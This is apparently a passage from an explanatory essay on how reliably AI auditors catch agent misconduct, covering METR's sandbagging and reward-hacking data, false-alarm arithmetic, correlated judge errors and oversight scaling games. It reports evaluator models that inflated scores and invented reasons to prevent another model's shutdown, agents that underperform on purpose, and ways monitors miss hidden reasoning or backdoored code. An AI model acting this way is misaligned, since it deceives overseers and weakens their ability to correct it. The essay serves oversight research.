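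Detection of reward hacking had therefore improved a good deal in a year, while detection of sandbagging had hardly improved. METR's results suggest that this is because the two leave different evidence. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference for reward hacking, which leaves traces in the code, but it made sandbagging harder to detect. An agent that deliberately gives a wrong answer may leave no sign of this except in its reasoning, so a better auditor would not help when that evidence is missing.

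### Misconduct made to order

METR searched its existing transcripts for sandbagging and found only mild signs of it, such as agents giving up with half of their budget unused, so it had to produce most of its examples. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, for instance by making subtle errors or refusing tasks related to cybersecurity. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model change such passages. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

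The 80% figure therefore measures how well auditors recognise sandbagging by one model from early 2025 that was told to underperform. Many of these examples are obvious because the agent writes down its plan. An agent that sandbagged without being told to might write down no such plan, and its work might look exactly like a weaker model's. Its transcript would then show nothing suspicious, and an auditor would have to compare its results across many tasks to notice anything. METR warns that its figures may overestimate real performance for this reason, and advises against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging.

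The reward hacking was real, but METR had only 103 examples, so each one shifts the catch rate by about a percentage point. METR found them by looking for unusual scores and keywords such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from AI classifiers. A cheat that earned a plausible score and used none of those words was less likely to get into the test. METR may have missed many of these, since it estimates that 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed harmless without checking, or about 490, are mislabelled, though some may contain only minor lapses.

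### Why most alarms can be false

Misconduct is usually rare, so an auditor with a false-positive rate of 5% can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 records, 2% of which show misconduct, and an auditor that catches 98% of those. The auditor raises 1,960 true alarms. It also flags 5% of the 98,000 harmless records, which makes 4,900 false alarms. The table shows how the balance between true and false alarms changes with the number of bad records.

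| Bad records out of 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20,000** | 19,600 | 4,000 | 83% |
| **2,000** | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| **100** | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

In the middle row, a person who spent 15 minutes on each alarm would need about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to review them all. Fifteen minutes is also very little time to review a transcript of several million tokens. For half of the alarms to be true, the auditor's false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 2%. Raising the alarm threshold would achieve this, but the auditor would also miss more real cases.

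### Counting misconduct and catching every case

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly all of it. The first half of this makes sense because an estimate can correct for false alarms without finding out which ones they are. If a is the share of records that raise an alarm, c the catch rate and f the false-positive rate, the violation rate is

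v = (a − f) / (c − f)

In the example, 6.86% of records raise an alarm, and (6.86 − 5) / (98 − 5) gives the correct 2%.

The estimate depends heavily on f, however. If the true false-positive rate on the company's records is 4% instead of 5%, the same number of alarms means that 3% of the records are bad, and if it is 6%, only 0.9% are. An error in the catch rate matters much less, since a catch rate of 80% instead of 98% would change the estimate only from 2% to 2.5%. MALT has 1,014 harmless transcripts that people have checked, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 5% to within about 1.3 percentage points. A company relying on that measurement could say only that between 0.6% and 3.4% of its records were bad, and its own agents' records may differ from METR's.

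It would be better for people to check a random sample of the alarms. If they read 500 and find that 143 are true, the bad records the auditor has caught make up between 1.7% and 2.2% of all records. If they also read 1,000 unflagged records and find nothing wrong, the auditor has probably missed no more than another 0.3%. This takes 1,500 readings instead of 6,860, and it doesn't depend on error rates from somebody else's data.

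Catching every case is much harder. The auditor in the example misses 40 bad records, and its output doesn't show which ones. The difficulty is greatest when a single case would matter. Wijk and colleagues, for example, found no agent that had erased part of its record. If one agent had done so and the auditor caught 80% of such cases, the search would still have had a one-in-five chance of missing it. The real chance could be higher, because an agent that succeeded would have removed the evidence.

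### Shared mistakes and favouritism

These calculations use an average catch rate, but an auditor may do worse than its average on agents that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models make the same mistakes. Their measure builds on

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

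Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If two models with that accuracy match on 91% of questions, the formula gives 0.5. The full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model is most likely to give and how confident it is.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects ability, because capable models resemble capable judges. But when the researchers allowed for accuracy, a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained for every judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice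 version of the questions, with 51% right against 41%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. But the cause may be shared mistakes rather than preference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overrate weaker models, especially those from the same company, and attributes this to judges and models sharing wrong answers. A judge that would give the same wrong answer itself will mark it as correct, whichever agent gives it. An answer key would help with this, but hiding the agent's identity wouldn't.

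Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, principals will depend more on AI auditors as those auditors become less independent of the agents they check. The evidence is only correlational, and it comes from multiple-choice tests, which may not predict how models do at a task like noticing that an agent has tampered with a clock.

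*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test, using records of coding and tool use. Monitors judged an action more leniently when it appeared in the conversation as their own previous step, but not when they were simply told that the same model had produced it. This favours auditing after the fact, since the auditor can read the transcript as an outside document. It also means that tests on stored examples can overstate how reliable a monitor will be when it checks its own work as it goes.

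### Adding a second auditor

A company could send every flagged record to a second auditor and keep only the alarms that both raise. In the earlier example, a second auditor with the same error rates, whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, would cut the false alarms from 4,900 to 245. To catch more cases, the company could instead have both auditors read every record and investigate anything either one flags, which would cut the expected number of missed records from 40 to less than one.

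Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shows how much of this benefit correlated mistakes can take away. Nine models from seven families judged whether one short text follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.2. However many similar judges one added, the total would never exceed 2.6. On the main set of questions the panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts were right in only 90.9% of cases.

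Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes on a task where it was 93% accurate, so ambiguity can't fully explain the correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. These errors may come partly from training and partly from unstated conventions that human raters follow but AI judges haven't learned.

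If the two auditors' mistakes had the correlation that Kohli measured, requiring both to agree would leave about 2,060 false alarms instead of 245. Investigating every record that either one flagged would leave about 16 bad records undetected instead of fewer than one. The correlation for agents' transcripts could be higher or lower, and a company can measure it only on records that people have labelled. A second auditor would still help, but much less than if the two auditors' mistakes were independent.

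### Reviews that could shut a model down

An auditor may also give a verdict that it has reason to know is wrong. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on experiments at the University of California, Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models each had to evaluate or manage another AI model at a fictional company. In some tests, the evaluator scored the other model's work, and company documents revealed that a low score would lead to the other model being shut down. The work was bad enough to fail, but some evaluators inflated the score to keep it above the threshold, although nobody had told them to protect the other model.

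In their private notes, some evaluators weighed accuracy against protecting their partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. A principal would notice a refusal but couldn't tell from a score alone that it was inflated.

A later replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and confirmed that they protected other models, and did so more when the records described a good working relationship. The size of the effect did not always replicate. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their set-up unchanged, perhaps because Google had updated the model.

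In the replication, the four models tested were about as protective when the AI model under review was replaced with a human employee who would lose their job. With 50 runs per condition, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result looks more like a general reluctance to cause harm than solidarity among AI systems, though the inflated score misleads the principal just as much either way.

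Not every model behaves like this. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on shutdown decisions and found that some secretly overrode the decision, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied fully.

In the Berkeley experiments, the evaluators knew what a bad score would lead to and often knew their history with the model under review. An auditor of transcripts needs to know neither, so a principal can withhold both. METR's analysts were also reading about runs that had already ended, so their charitable summaries more likely came from the influence of the agents' own reasoning than from a wish to protect the agents.

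### When the agent is more capable than the auditor

Principals may also want to audit agents that are more capable than any auditor they trust. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this gap with four games between an auditor and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the opponent's rating in the game is H and the auditor's is G, the auditor wins with probability

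1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The auditor's chance of winning is 50% when the ratings are equal and 9% when it is 400 points behind. General ability doesn't convert point for point into skill at a game, so the researchers fitted a line for each role that relates skill in that role to general rating. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

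| Game | The auditor's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| **Mafia** | identify a hidden enemy in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| **Backdoor Code** | notice malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | stop an AI from escaping in a narrated story | 9.4% |

Greater general ability helped the auditor more than the opponent in three of the games, including debate, but it helped the opponent more in Backdoor Code, the game closest to auditing an agent's work. More capable opponents won that game more often because more of their programs worked, and a program that failed its tests counted as a win for the auditor. They did not hide their malicious code any better. Among the models that played, even the strongest opponents won only about half of their games against the weakest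 auditors, so the 10% is an extrapolation.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified and that the opponents deceived because a prompt told them to. Unlike these players, an auditor of finished transcripts can also read a record many times with different questions, and it often has the agent's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when it has more time to think, and that the extra time helps more when it can read the agent's reasoning. Access to the reasoning will help less if agents do more of it without writing it down.

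The success rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how well models audit transcripts, but the MALT results may be too optimistic. GPT-6 Astra came out more than a year after o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the newest auditors were reading the work of much weaker agents. A company that audits its current agents doesn't have auditors that much stronger than the agents. METR had also published many of the transcripts a year earlier, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. To learn what catch rate to expect, a company would need human labels for transcripts from agents as capable as the auditor, including some agents that misbehaved without being told to.
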